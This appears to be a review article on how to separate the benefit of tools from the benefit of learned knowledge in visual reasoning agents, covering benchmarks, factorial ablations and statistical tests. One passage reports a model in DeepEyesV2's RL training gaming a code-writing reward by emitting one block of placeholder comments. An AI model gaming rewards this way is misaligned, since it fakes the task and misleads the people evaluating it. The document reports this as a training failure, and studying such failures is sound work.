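# Tool access and learned knowledge as sources of performance gains in visual reasoning agents

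## Visual reasoning agents, their tools and the two ways they learn

A visual reasoning agent is an AI system that answers questions about images and can use tools before it replies, such as cropping a photograph, running a program or searching the web. Such agents do well on many benchmarks, and developers often attribute the gains to the tools. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines that claim and opens with an example. An agent receives a street-food picture and a question about what a glove in it is made of. It writes and runs a short Python program, then answers. The program only loads the original picture and displays it again, without cropping or enlarging it, so the agent gains no new information. A second model, with no tools, answers correctly on its first try.

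A benchmark that checks only final answers would count a correct reply from the agent as a success with tools, but it would provide very little evidence of whether the tools helped. The agent may have answered from the picture alone or from something it learned in training. To tell these cases apart, it helps to start with what a model receives as input when given a picture.

### What reaches the model

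A vision-language model takes in both images and text, and usually has three parts (Wu and Xie, 2023, *V\**). A vision encoder turns the image into numerical features. A projection module converts those features into tokens, the units a language model reads, and the language model writes the answer.

Small details tend to disappear at the first step. The encoders common in 2023 took images of 224 by 224 or 336 by 336 pixels, and software shrank anything larger to fit. Wu and Xie's encoder produced 256 tokens per image, in a 16 by 16 grid. For a photograph 2,246 pixels wide, the average in their test set, each token covers a square about 140 pixels on a side. A clock 60 pixels across shrinks to six pixels and shares its token with the wall behind it. The language model receives nothing from the larger version, so it can only guess or answer that it cannot tell.

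Wang, Ding and colleagues (2024) checked this on four models in *Divide, Conquer and Combine*. They cropped large photographs around the relevant objects at several sizes, so that the question stayed the same while the surroundings grew. All four models became less accurate as the image got bigger. Accuracy recovered when the researchers supplied only the key region, and a written description of the objects, without the answer, helped about as much. So on these questions, the models mostly lacked information and could reason well enough once they had it.

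Newer models accept many more pixels, but more pixels use more tokens, and a model can hold only a limited number of tokens at once. Lai, Li and colleagues (2026) met this limit in *Mini-o3*, where they built an agent on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that many of these agents share. By default, the model takes up to about 12 million pixels per image, while an 8K photograph has around 33 million. At the 12-million setting, the agent examined images for one turn on average and scored 36.1% on the researchers' hardest questions. With a cap of 2 million, it averaged 6.5 turns and scored 48.0%. At half a million, the images became too coarse and the score fell to 36.4%. How much a zoom tool appears to help therefore depends partly on how much image detail the model receives initially.

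### The loop and the tools

Lai and colleagues describe their agent, Mini-o3, as working in a cycle of thought, action and observation. The model writes out some reasoning, then either answers or selects a region to inspect. To select a region, it gives the coordinates of a box and specifies which image to crop (the original or an earlier crop). Software cuts out the region and adds it as a new image to the history that the model reads on its next turn. The cycle ends when the agent answers or reaches a limit. Mini-o3 had at most six turns per question in training and up to 32 in testing.

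Crop-and-zoom can help because the crop comes from the full-resolution file, so a label that filled only part of one token in the original view can be encoded with a whole image's worth of tokens. The glove code returned the same picture, so it didn't have this advantage.

Cropping is one of several image-manipulation tools. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026) gave their agent tools for cropping, rotating and flipping images, and for drawing points or straight lines on them. Rotation makes a document scanned upside down easier to read, and a line across a chart makes it easier to read a value off the axis.

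Code is more general. In *AGENTVISTA* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the agent can run Python with the input images already loaded, which lets it measure regions, compare colours or do arithmetic. Code overlaps with image manipulation, because a program can crop too. Cropping was the most frequent image operation in the code that Su and colleagues inspected, so a study of "code tools" may largely be a study of zooming.

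Search tools, unlike cropping, bring in facts that the picture does not contain, such as the strength of a beer when the can does not show it. Su and colleagues' agents can search the web by text, look for images by description or by example, and open a page to read it.

Commercial models now combine all of this. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) introduced o3 and o4-mini, which crop, zoom and rotate pictures while reasoning, and also use Python and web search. It also listed redundant tool calls among the models' limitations, so the glove example is not unusual.

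### Learning in the weights and learning in text

An agent can also improve by learning from earlier tasks. The more familiar way to learn is to change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate worked examples. Lai and colleagues wrote six demonstrations of multi-step visual search, had an existing model imitate them on new questions, and kept about 6,000 of the trajectories it produced, all with correct final answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts and receives a reward, here usually for a correct final answer. The usual algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples a group of attempts at one question and scores each attempt by its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes above-average attempts more likely and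 below-average ones less likely, while limiting how much each update can change the model.

SFT and RL seem to teach different things. When Lai and colleagues trained their agent with RL alone, it averaged one turn on the questions it got right and scored 25.4% on their hardest set, compared with 44.4% when they used both stages. The base model had probably seen few long tool-using trajectories, so RL had little multi-turn tool use to reinforce.

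Another problem with rewarding only the final answer is that an attempt that redisplays the picture and then answers correctly gets the same reward as one that finds the decisive crop. Dong and colleagues complain that earlier RL methods reward either the outcome alone or any tool call, and that the resulting agents often call tools less than once per question. Their first training stage rewards the tool call itself, for example by how well a crop covers the right region, and penalizes missing part of the target ten times as heavily as including extra background. Only the second stage rewards answers. When they combined both rewards in a single stage, their models frequently fell back on reasoning in text alone.

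The other way to learn is to store knowledge as text, without changing the model's weights. *XSKILL* (Jiang, Su and colleagues, 2026) stores two kinds. An "experience" is a short tip that pairs a situation with an action, such as rotating an upside-down image before looking for objects in it. A "skill" is a longer document with a workflow and reusable code templates for a class of problems. To collect this knowledge, the agent attempts each training task several times. A model with access to the correct answers then compares the successes with the failures and writes down what made the difference. For a new task, the system identifies subtasks, retrieves the most similar experiences, adapts them and the skill document to the image, and adds the result to the agent's prompt.

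The effect of stored knowledge is easier to measure than the effect of training. A researcher can delete stored knowledge from the prompt and rerun the same model, but training can't be removed from a model's weights this way, so the comparison needs a second model, which may differ in other ways too. Stored knowledge can also be moved between models. Jiang and colleagues, for example, gave GPT-5-mini and o4-mini knowledge that Gemini-3-Flash had accumulated.

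### The benchmarks

Three benchmarks in this field mainly test whether a model can find something small. *Deep But Reliable (2025)*, which uses all three, reports that their images have 2K to 8K resolution and that the questions concern small targets.

V\* Bench, or V\*, is the oldest of these benchmarks. Wu and Xie built it from 191 photographs, with 115 questions about an attribute of an object and 76 about the relative position of two objects. One question asks what a stool is made of and offers plastic, wood, steel and bamboo. People scored 98.95%, GPT-4V, a leading model in 2023, scored 54.97%, and random guessing scored 35.99%. By April 2025, OpenAI had reported 95.7% with image tools and called the benchmark largely solved, so later methods have almost no room to show a gain.

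HR-Bench, from Wang and colleagues, uses higher-resolution images. It has 200 questions, again on attributes and relative positions, in an 8K version and a 4K version cropped around the relevant objects. *Four Tokens to Find Waldo* (2026) reproduces an 8K example in which the model has to read blurry text in a photograph and succeeds by also cropping a clearer sign nearby. To keep the order of the options from affecting the score, Wang and colleagues ask the model each question once for every rotation of the options and average the results.

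VisualProbe, which Lai and colleagues made for Mini-o3, adds many distractors, which are objects that resemble the target. It has 4,000 training questions and 500 test questions at three levels of difficulty. Dong and colleagues, who train partly on VisualProbe, give an example in which the model must read a label in one corner of a piece of yellow fabric on a particular shelf of one of the cabinets in the picture. An agent often has to look in several wrong places before it finds the target. In Lai and colleagues' tests, DeepEyes, an agent that learned to zoom through RL, scored 83.3% on V\* but only 35.1% on VisualProbe's hard questions.

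*TIR-Bench* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) was designed to cover uses of tools beyond finding things. Its 1,215 examples span 13 kinds of task, including mazes, jigsaws, rotated text and underexposed photographs. In one kind, the model must say what share of a picture an object fills, and the wrong options differ from the correct answer by eight percentage points. That difference is hard to judge by eye but fairly easy to detect with a program that counts pixels.

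VisualToolBench also focuses on transforming an image before reading it, and in Jiang and colleagues' set-up the agent can search the web, visit pages and run code. They illustrate this type of problem with an upside-down picture containing small objects, which the agent has to rotate and then crop. Su and colleagues object that VisualToolBench's images are prepared to suit particular operations, so the task is less like working from an ordinary photograph.

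The AgentVista benchmark has 209 tasks based on realistic requests, and these usually need several kinds of tool. In one task, the agent gets an image of many beer cans and must find which German-brewed beer above 5% alcohol contains the most alcohol per can. It has to zoom in to read the brands, search for each beer's strength and can volume, and multiply the two. Two beers tie at 39.5 ml of alcohol each. GPT-5 averaged 12.67 tool-calling turns per task on AgentVista, compared with 4.46 on VisualToolBench and 2.92 on TIR-Bench.

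The newer benchmarks are designed in ways that favour tools. Li and colleagues told the annotators of several TIR-Bench tasks to write problems that they judged would require manipulating the image. Su and colleagues excluded from AgentVista any task that Gemini-2.5-Pro solved with its tools disabled. This is a sensible way to find hard problems for agents, but a large gain from tools on such a benchmark is weak evidence of how often everyday questions need them. The filter also doesn't remove every task the model can solve without tools. Gemini-2.5-Pro still scored 17.89% without them when Jiang and colleagues tested it on AgentVista, presumably in part because a model that fails a task once may solve it on another run.

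### Scores and baselines

Because results vary between runs, researchers use more than one metric. Accuracy is the share of questions a system answers correctly, normally with one attempt at each. On a benchmark as small as V\* or AgentVista, one question is worth about half a percentage point, so small differences in accuracy can easily be due to chance. Average@k (Avg@k in some papers) is the average share of correct answers when the system attempts every question k times, which reduces the noise. Pass@k is the share of questions the system solves at least once in k attempts. A question solved in one of four attempts counts as 0.25 towards the Average@4 total and 1 towards the Pass@4 total.

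Jiang and colleagues treat Pass@4 as an upper bound on what an agent can do. That bound can be far above ordinary performance. On AgentVista, Su and colleagues found that Gemini-3-Flash solved 51.67% of tasks at least once in 16 attempts, but picking one of the 16 answers at random gave only 18.05%. Pass@k is also a poor guide on multiple-choice tests, because random guessing would give at least one correct answer in four attempts on about 68% of questions with four options and 94% of questions with two.

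Each of these scores needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline determines what the comparison shows. The no-tool baseline is the score of a model that answers from the original image without calling tools. Comparing an agent that has tools with this baseline shows whether tool access raises the score. The tool-only baseline is the score of an agent that has the same tools but none of the learning being tested, so it shows whether the learning adds anything beyond tool access.

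Suppose a model scores 21% on its own and 30% when given tools and a store of learned skills. The tools alone could account for all nine points. If the agent scores 29% with the tools but without the skills, nearly all of the gain comes from the tools. If it scores 22%, most of the gain comes from adding the skills, though they may help only because the agent has tools to apply them to. Testing this requires a fourth condition, with learned knowledge but no tools.

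The tool-only baseline is harder to measure when the agent learns by updating its weights. A base model that has never practised calling tools may do badly with them because it gets the format wrong or stops after one call. Its score then reflects its unfamiliarity with the tools as well as their usefulness, so a training method that only fixes the unfamiliarity will appear to have improved the agent's perception.

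## How to divide a gain between tools and knowledge

The fourth condition, learned knowledge without tools, completes a factorial design, which tests every combination of the two factors: neither, tools only, knowledge only and both. All four conditions use the same questions and grading. The design also works with more than two factors. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) tests all eight on-off combinations of three tools in agents that translate mathematics into a proof-checking language.

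### The four conditions

The scores below, in percent correct, are invented.

| | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Without learned knowledge | 40 | 50 |
| With learned knowledge | 46 | 62 |

Tools alone add 10 points and knowledge alone adds 6. If the two effects simply added up, the agent with both would score 56. It scores 62, and the extra 6 points are the interaction:

interaction = both − tools only − knowledge only + neither = 62 − 50 − 46 + 40 = 6

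A positive interaction means tools and knowledge together improve performance by more than the sum of their separate gains. For example, an agent might have learned where shops usually put price labels, which helps mostly if it can zoom in on them. The interaction is negative when the gains overlap. If training has taught the agent to read small text unaided, it will already get some questions right that it would otherwise have needed to zoom in to answer.

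Scores near the ceiling also lower the interaction. If the model scores 70% with neither, 90% with tools alone and 85% with knowledge alone, adding both gains to the baseline gives 105%. A score can't exceed 100%, so the interaction has to be negative whatever the mechanism. This is a problem on V\*, where there is little room for a gain.

Complete sets of four scores are uncommon, but Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) published enough data in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* to construct them for a text agent. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from two different paragraphs. The only tool was a search over ten paragraphs. They then tested the trained and untrained models with different search limits, using 100 questions of each type and 64 attempts per question. The interactions in the last column are calculated from the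 single-attempt scores.

| Question type, training and search limit | Neither | Search only | Training only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge, SFT, 5 searches | 1.1 | 36.3 | 5.6 | 27.4 | −13.4 |
| Comparison, RL, 5 searches | 1.5 | 18.6 | 8.3 | 27.8 | +2.4 |
| Comparison, RL, 2 searches | 1.5 | 31.6 | 8.3 | 29.9 | −8.5 |

In a bridge question, such as one asking for the nationality of a film's director, the second search depends on the result of the first. Supervised fine-tuning made the model slightly better at these questions without search but clearly worse with search.

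The two comparison rows differ only in the search limit, but the interaction has opposite signs in them. The untrained model did much worse with five searches than with two, while the RL model, which was trained with up to five, scored about the same either way. So part of what RL taught the model seems to be how to handle a higher search limit. An experiment with only one limit would have shown either a small synergy or a substantial overlap, depending on the limit.

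The 1.5% in the "neither" column also looks suspiciously low. These questions compare two named things, so there are few plausible answers and guessing should do better. Zhai and colleagues used the same prompt, which tells the model to search, in all their HotpotQA runs. When the untrained model couldn't search, it may often have failed to give an answer in the required form. If so, some of the "training only" gain comes just from learning to give one. The no-tool condition needs a prompt written for a model without tools.

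### Order and the Shapley value

In the invented example, knowledge raises the score by 6 points if the researcher adds it first and by 12 if the tools are already there. Tools raise it by 10 points if they come first and by 16 if the knowledge is already there. All four numbers are correct, but a paper about a new memory system will naturally report the 12, and a paper about a new tool may report the 16. Readers who add 12 and 16 get 28 points, which is more than the whole gain of 22 because it counts the interaction twice.

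Ablation studies, which remove one part at a time from a finished system, have the same problem. *What Is a Skill Worth?* (2026) tests this method on artificial skills with known contributions. Removing one skill at a time counted complementary pairs twice. It gave no credit to redundant pairs, because either skill could replace the other.

The Shapley value, from game theory, deals with this by averaging each factor's gain over every order in which the factors could be added. Tools get (10 + 16) / 2 = 13 points and knowledge gets (6 + 12) / 2 = 9, which add up to 22. With two factors, each gets its separate effect plus half of the interaction.

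The method extends to more components, but each one doubles the number of conditions. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) covers all 32 combinations of five components in a text agent. On HotpotQA, tools had a Shapley value of +0.177 on a scale where 1 is a perfect score, and memory had −0.016, which was not significantly different from zero. On a set of 100 arithmetic problems, the agent with all five components scored 24%, while the best combination, which had three, scored 43%.

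A Shapley value can mislead when the interaction is large. *CO-GRAFT* (2026) put an RL-trained model into different combinations of a search agent's four roles. With Llama-3.2-3B, using the trained model for reasoning alone added 0.1 points, yet reasoning had a Shapley value of 10.3. Almost all of that value came from interactions, mainly with the role that makes decisions, so 10.3 greatly overstates the benefit of improving reasoning alone. Splitting an interaction equally among the roles involved is a convention for sharing credit and doesn't show the mechanism, so a paper that reports Shapley values should also report the underlying scores.

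### When the knowledge-only score is missing

Many comparisons have only three of the four conditions, including the one Jiang and colleagues used to test stored experiences and skills. If the score of 46 were missing from the invented example, a researcher would still know that knowledge adds 12 points to an agent with tools. That is enough to decide whether to install the memory system, but not to tell whether the memory helped the agent use its tools or just helped it answer questions.

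If K is the missing score, the interaction is 52 − K. If K is 52, the knowledge adds 12 points with or without tools, and the interaction is zero. If K is 40, the knowledge adds nothing without tools, and the interaction is 12. K could even be 34 if a long prompt about unavailable tools distracts the model, and the interaction would then be 18. The Shapley value of the knowledge would be 12, 6 or 3 points respectively, but the published scores would be the same in all three cases.

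K may differ from the no-tool score even when the stored knowledge is mostly advice about tools, because advice such as "check nearby signs for the same word" could help a model that only has the original picture. The condition is also awkward to run, since some of the stored text tells the agent to do things it can't do. Removing those instructions makes the prompt sensible but changes the knowledge being tested.

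To measure knowledge in the weights, a researcher can test the trained model with its tools switched off. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran this test repeatedly during training. Their "tool-induced drift" is how much the gap between scores with and without tools has changed since training began, which is the interaction defined above. What the model knows may still depend on the tools it trained with. In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) found that an agent trained and tested without tools scored 58.1% on spatial questions, while one that had tools available but had almost stopped using them by the end of training scored 59.2%.

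### How much of the difference is noise

Small benchmarks make interactions hard to measure. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool. A score p on n questions then has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is roughly how far the score would typically move with a new sample of questions. V\*, HR-Bench and AgentVista each have about 200 questions, so a score near 50% on any of them has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

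Standard errors from independent samples combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. The standard error is therefore 5 points for the difference between two scores and about 7 for the interaction, which uses four scores. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors each way, so the invented interaction of 6 points would have an interval from −8 to 20. The total gain of 22 points would be clearly distinguishable from zero on the same data. Distinguishing a 6-point interaction from zero would take more than 1,000 questions per condition.

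Using the same questions in every condition reduces the noise. Some questions are hard for every version of the agent, and a sample with many of them lowers all four scores together, so much of this effect cancels on subtraction. Miller gives the standard error of a difference between scores A and B as

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two conditions' results across questions. If r is 0.5, the standard error of a difference falls from 5 points to 3.5. For the interaction, the researcher calculates "both − tools only − knowledge only + neither" for each question and averages the results. If every pair of conditions has a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls from 7 points to 5. That is still too large to confirm a 6-point interaction, which would take about 530 questions.

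Repeated attempts reduce only the noise from the model's own randomness. In an example where question difficulty is spread evenly, Miller calculates that four answers per question halve the variance of a score, and that unlimited answers can't cut it by more than two thirds. The remaining variance comes from the choice of questions. For the same reason, 200 questions asked with the options in four different orders don't provide as much information as 800 different questions. Counting them as 800 would give a standard error of 1.8 points, which is too small.

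When each answer is simply right or wrong, researchers often compare two conditions with McNemar's test. It ignores every question on which the two conditions agree and uses only those that changed. Let b be the number that went from wrong to right, and c the number that went from right to wrong. If the conditions were equally good, each changed question would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a fair coin. The exact version of the test, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses to compare language models on Yiddish, calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives the common approximation:

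χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

In the invented example with 200 questions, adding knowledge to an agent with tools raises the number of correct answers from 100 to 124. If 40 wrong answers became right and 16 right answers became wrong, χ² is 9.4 and the probability of such a lopsided split by chance is about 0.2%. If the counts were 90 and 66, χ² is 3.4 and the probability is about 7%. Both cases have the same two accuracies, so a reader can't do this test without knowing how many answers changed in each direction.

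On agent benchmarks, gaps of a couple of percentage points are often not statistically significant. In *DRBENCHER* (2026), which has 268 research questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.1% and Gemini Flash scored 18.4%, a difference that was not significant under McNemar's test. The gap between Opus and GPT-5.2, which scored 10.6%, was clearly significant.

McNemar's test compares only two conditions, so it can't directly test an interaction, which requires testing the difference between the effect of knowledge with tools and its effect without them. Researchers sometimes infer an interaction because only the effect with tools is significant. That inference is invalid because an effect of 12 points can be significant and an effect of 6 points not, even when the difference between them is well within the noise.

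Four conditions also allow six pairwise comparisons, and each additional test raises the chance of at least one false positive. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs at the 5% level produced at least one false positive in 19% of the simulations. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, reduced this to 4%. A researcher who mainly cares about the interaction can avoid much of the problem by naming it in advance as the only comparison to test.

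### What a tool can add in principle

Lin and Xu (2025) proved in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* that a tool can enlarge the set of solutions a language model can reach. A solution is the whole sequence of text that leads to the answer, including any tool calls and their results. It counts as reachable if the model produces it with at least some small probability ε. Without this threshold, almost any text would count as reachable, because a language model gives almost every string a tiny chance.

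Lin and Xu's theorem is that, for some ε and some family of problems, a model with a tool can reach everything the same model can reach without it, and more. They argue that the model can always ignore the tool and write the solution it would have written anyway. To show that the tool can also add solutions, they construct a problem that needs the output of a random function, a string of m bits that looks unrelated to the input. The tool computes the string in one call. Without the tool, the model has to guess, and succeeds with probability 2^−m, about one in a million for 20 bits. If the string is long enough, only the model with the tool produces the solution with a probability above the threshold.

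The proof assumes that the two systems share the same model and that the tool always returns the same output for the same input. It shows only that such problems exist, so we can't use it to predict how many benchmark questions a tool will help with. The step about ignoring the tool may also fail for a real agent, which gives some of its probability to tool calls. That could push a text solution that only just passed the threshold below it, so tools can still do harm in practice.

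Lin and Xu's second theorem, which depends less on an artificial problem, concerns what a model can do within a limited number of tokens. A program that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, while working through the checks in words takes many millions. Whatever the limit, a model can solve a large enough problem of this kind only by running code.

Lin and Xu's experiment is harder to interpret than their theorem, because the agent had both Python and RL training, while the plain Qwen3-8B model had neither. On 512 difficult mathematics problems, the agent solved 82.0% at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 68.4% for the plain model. Only the agent solved 15.4% of the problems, and only the plain model solved 1.8%. The net gain of nearly 14 points includes whatever the training added. Lin and Xu did train a text-only model with RL, but left it out of this comparison.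 We therefore can't tell from the experiment how much of the gain came from the tool, though the theorem doesn't depend on this result.

### Missing information and missing computation

Lin and Xu extend their argument informally to search engines, whose results a model would otherwise have to guess. Much the same reasoning applies to a crop. Suppose two photographs are identical except for a price label, which reads £12 in one and £17 in the other. If shrinking turns both labels into the same grey smudge, the model receives the same input from both pictures. It must give both the same answer, or the same mix of answers, whatever its weights. If the two prices are equally common, its accuracy can't average more than 50%. Training can't teach the model to read the smudged label, though it could teach it that one price is more common.

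Under the data processing inequality, a rule from information theory, processing a signal cannot add information about its source. *MIRL* (2026) applies this rule by analogy to the later stages of a model's reasoning, where a detail missing from the model's initial description of an image is unlikely to reappear in the answer. Cropping avoids this limit because it uses the original image file rather than the description.

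Other tools perform a computation on information the model already has, such as counting the pixels of a large, plainly visible object, as in TIR-Bench's questions about area. A model could also learn to estimate the area better, so training can at least partly replace the tool.

The two cases should give different results in the four conditions. If the agent lacks information, knowledge alone should do little more than improve its guesses, but knowing where to look should help once the agent can crop, so the interaction is positive. If the agent lacks a computation and training supplies it, the knowledge-only score should rise and leave less for the tool to fix, so the interaction is negative. A researcher can't infer the case from the sign alone, though, because a ceiling or a badly chosen prompt can also change the sign.

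It also matters where information is lost. Once software has shrunk an image, no change to the model's weights will recover the lost pixels. But information can also be lost inside the model. *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measured this loss in the projection module by trying to reconstruct the encoder's features from the projected ones. The parts of an image with the greatest loss predicted where models struggled with questions. Better training of the projection could, in principle, preserve more of that information.

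A successful zoom doesn't prove that information was missing. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (2026) cites earlier work on a method called HiDe, in which hiding the background raised accuracy without any increase in resolution. The target was no sharper than before, so the model must have had useful information about it and failed to use it. To distinguish missing information from unused information, *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* takes questions that a zoom fixed and tries several substitutes: hiding the background, encoding the region again at the same density, enlarging the pixels the model has already seen, or supplying the original full-resolution pixels. If only the original pixels work, the model probably lacked the detail, but if enlarging the old pixels is enough, the model already had the detail it needed.

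Some developers train models on zoomed images so that the models can answer without zooming, which *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) describes as distillation. This can work on new pictures only if the ordinary view contains enough information or the model has learned to make better guesses. It can't enable a model to read a price label that is illegible in the ordinary view.

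A model may also be unable to learn some computations. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), two Qwen3 models worked on a long symbolic problem with code up to step 31 and then had to do step 32 without it. They still had the full history, but got the next step right at most 0.4% of the time, about what chance would give. Extra turns to revise the answer didn't help, so the earlier success had come from running the code, not from more time to think. More training might improve this, but Lin and Xu's token limit would still apply to a large enough problem.

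Search is an intermediate case. A model can learn the strength of a particular beer in training, even if the photograph doesn't show it, but it can't learn what a blurred label says in a photograph it has never seen. *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) proves that the number of parameters in a model limits how many facts it can store in its weights, but not how many it can look up. A search tool may therefore add nothing on questions about famous brands and a great deal on questions about obscure ones, even if the pictures are equally clear.

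## Switching tools off in agents trained to use them

Guo and colleagues, who described the glove example, tested the open agents Thyme and DeepEyesV2 with tools allowed and then with tools forbidden. They used 15 benchmarks with about 28,000 questions in total on photographs, text in images, charts and visual mathematics.

### The two agents and a model trained without tools

Thyme and DeepEyesV2 both start from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and write Python to edit images or do arithmetic. DeepEyesV2 can also search the web. Thyme called tools on 804 of the questions, about 3%, while DeepEyesV2 called them on nearly all of them.

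Their training partly explains this. In *Thyme*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned their model on about 500,000 examples, including 100,000 without code so that it would learn to answer easy questions directly. They also noticed that RL could make a model stop using code, because one stray character can make a program fail.

Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had the same problem in *DeepEyesV2* when they tried RL without fine-tuning first. Their model wrote faulty code for a while and then stopped using tools. When they added a reward for writing code, it learned to write exactly one block per question, usually containing only placeholder comments. They therefore fine-tuned the model on tool-using demonstrations first, then ran RL on questions that it rarely solved unaided but could solve with tools. They report that RL then made DeepEyesV2 more selective about calling tools, which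 is hard to reconcile with what Guo and colleagues observed. A different prompt or model version could explain the conflict, but the two papers don't show whether either does.

An agent trained with tools has not learned to work without them, so forbidding them may lower its score for reasons unrelated to what the tools provide. As a second comparison, Guo and colleagues trained the Pure-Text Reasoner, also from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without any tool calls. They took 53,000 visual examples from DeepEyesV2's fine-tuning data and had a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, rewrite the worked solutions without tools. For RL, they kept 30,000 of DeepEyesV2's 82,000 questions, choosing those that the model solved on some attempts but not all, and rewarded correct final answers.

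The Pure-Text Reasoner therefore differs from DeepEyesV2 in more than its lack of tools. The filter may have helped it by removing questions that give GRPO no training signal: when a group of attempts is all right or all wrong, none scores above the group's average. But its rewritten solutions came from a weaker model than the commercial models that wrote DeepEyesV2's originals. The Pure-Text Reasoner matches Thyme even less closely, because Thyme had different training data.

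### Scores with tools allowed and forbidden

The table gives percentage scores on seven of the benchmarks. TreeBench tests detailed reasoning about natural scenes, OCRBench tests reading, and MathVista and MathVerse contain mathematics problems with pictures or diagrams.

| Benchmark | DeepEyesV2, tools | DeepEyesV2, no tools | Thyme, tools | Thyme, no tools | Pure-Text Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
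| V\* | 82.2 | 80.6 | 82.7 | 83.8 | 83.2 |
| HR-Bench 4K | 76.1 | 74.8 | 77.0 | 78.5 | 77.3 |
| TreeBench | 41.5 | 33.1 | 38.8 | 37.5 | 42.2 |
| OCRBench | 81.4 | 86.6 | 86.5 | 87.5 | 88.8 |
| ChartQA | 88.1 | 83.3 | 87.7 | 87.2 | 83.4 |
| MathVista | 72.5 | 73.8 | 71.9 | 71.7 | 74.6 |
| MathVerse | 52.2 | 48.6 | 47.3 | 41.6 | 51.6 |

Averaged over all 15 benchmarks, tools add about 0.3 points to DeepEyesV2's score and 0.5 to Thyme's, but some differences on individual benchmarks are too large to be chance. The published percentages imply that on TreeBench, tools corrected 78 of DeepEyesV2's wrong answers and made 44 of its right answers wrong, a significant difference on McNemar's test (χ² = 8.9). On ChartQA, tools corrected about 220 answers and made about 95 wrong. On OCRBench, tools lowered the score, correcting about 13 answers and making about 65 wrong.

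On HR-Bench 4K, the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 71.6% without tools. Hong and colleagues credited DeepEyesV2's improvement over that score to tool use, but DeepEyesV2 keeps most of the improvement when it is forbidden to use tools, and Thyme keeps all of its own.

Hong and colleagues also tested the untrained model with tools, so combining the two papers gives V\* scores for all four conditions. The model scores 78.5% with neither training nor tools, 63.9% with tools only, 80.6% with training only and 82.2% with both. Tools lowered the untrained model's score by 14.6 points and raised the trained model's by 1.6, an interaction of 16.2 points. Most of the interaction therefore comes from the model learning to operate tools that had previously hurt its performance.

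### Which questions the agents solve

Two systems with equal scores may solve different questions, so Guo and colleagues also compared which questions each system solved. At least one of DeepEyesV2 without tools and the Pure-Text Reasoner could also solve 93.2% of the questions that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%. They conclude that tools rarely let these agents solve a problem that could not be solved without tools.

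The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because it pools two systems. Without tools, DeepEyesV2 alone solves about 85% of the questions it solves with them, and Thyme about 91%. On TreeBench, the figure for DeepEyesV2 is only 54%. Pooling also increases the overlap due to chance. If two systems guess at random on questions with four options, at least one of them will be right on 44% of any solved set.

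The overlap would also be below 100% if tools did nothing, because an agent doesn't solve exactly the same questions every time. Suppose an agent always solves half the questions in a benchmark, never solves 30%, and gets the remaining 20% right half the time. Its score will be close to 60% on every run. A second run will solve only about 92% of the questions the first one solved, and two further runs together will solve about 96%. The remaining 4% would look like questions only the first run could solve.

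To interpret the 93.2%, we would need to compare it with the overlap between repeated runs of DeepEyesV2 with tools. Guo and colleagues repeated their evaluations and report that scores varied by at most 1.3 points, but they don't report how much the sets of solved problems overlapped.

Thyme offers a rough substitute because it rarely called tools. On LogicVista, a test of logical reasoning, it made no calls, yet 14.4% of the questions it solved, about 31, count as solved only with tools. Across all 15 benchmarks, about 680 of Thyme's successes are in this category, and at most 36 of them involved a tool call. The rest must come from the change of prompt or from ordinary variation between runs.

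In the same data, Thyme lost about 9% of the questions it had solved without calling a tool when the prompt forbade tools. DeepEyesV2 lost 15% of all the questions it had solved. If DeepEyesV2 is about as unstable as Thyme, more than half of its loss has nothing to do with tools, and the 6.8% of successes that Guo and colleagues attribute to tools alone is probably too high.

Overlap can also be high when tools are useful. If tools raised an agent's score from 60% to 70% without spoiling any correct answers, the agent without tools would still solve 86% of the questions it solved with them. Comparing how many answers tools corrected with how many they spoiled is more informative. On the questions where DeepEyesV2 called a tool, it was right both with and without tools 52.3% of the time and wrong both times 29.0% of the time. Tools corrected 9.3% of the answers and spoiled 9.4%, or roughly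 2,600 questions each. For Thyme, the corresponding rates were 71.3% right both times, 20.3% wrong both times, 4.5% corrected and 4.0% spoiled.

Thyme's rates are weak evidence about individual kinds of task. It called tools on only 16 of about 7,500 chart questions. Tools appear to have corrected four of those 16 answers (25%), measured against the Pure-Text Reasoner.

### What else changes when tools are forbidden

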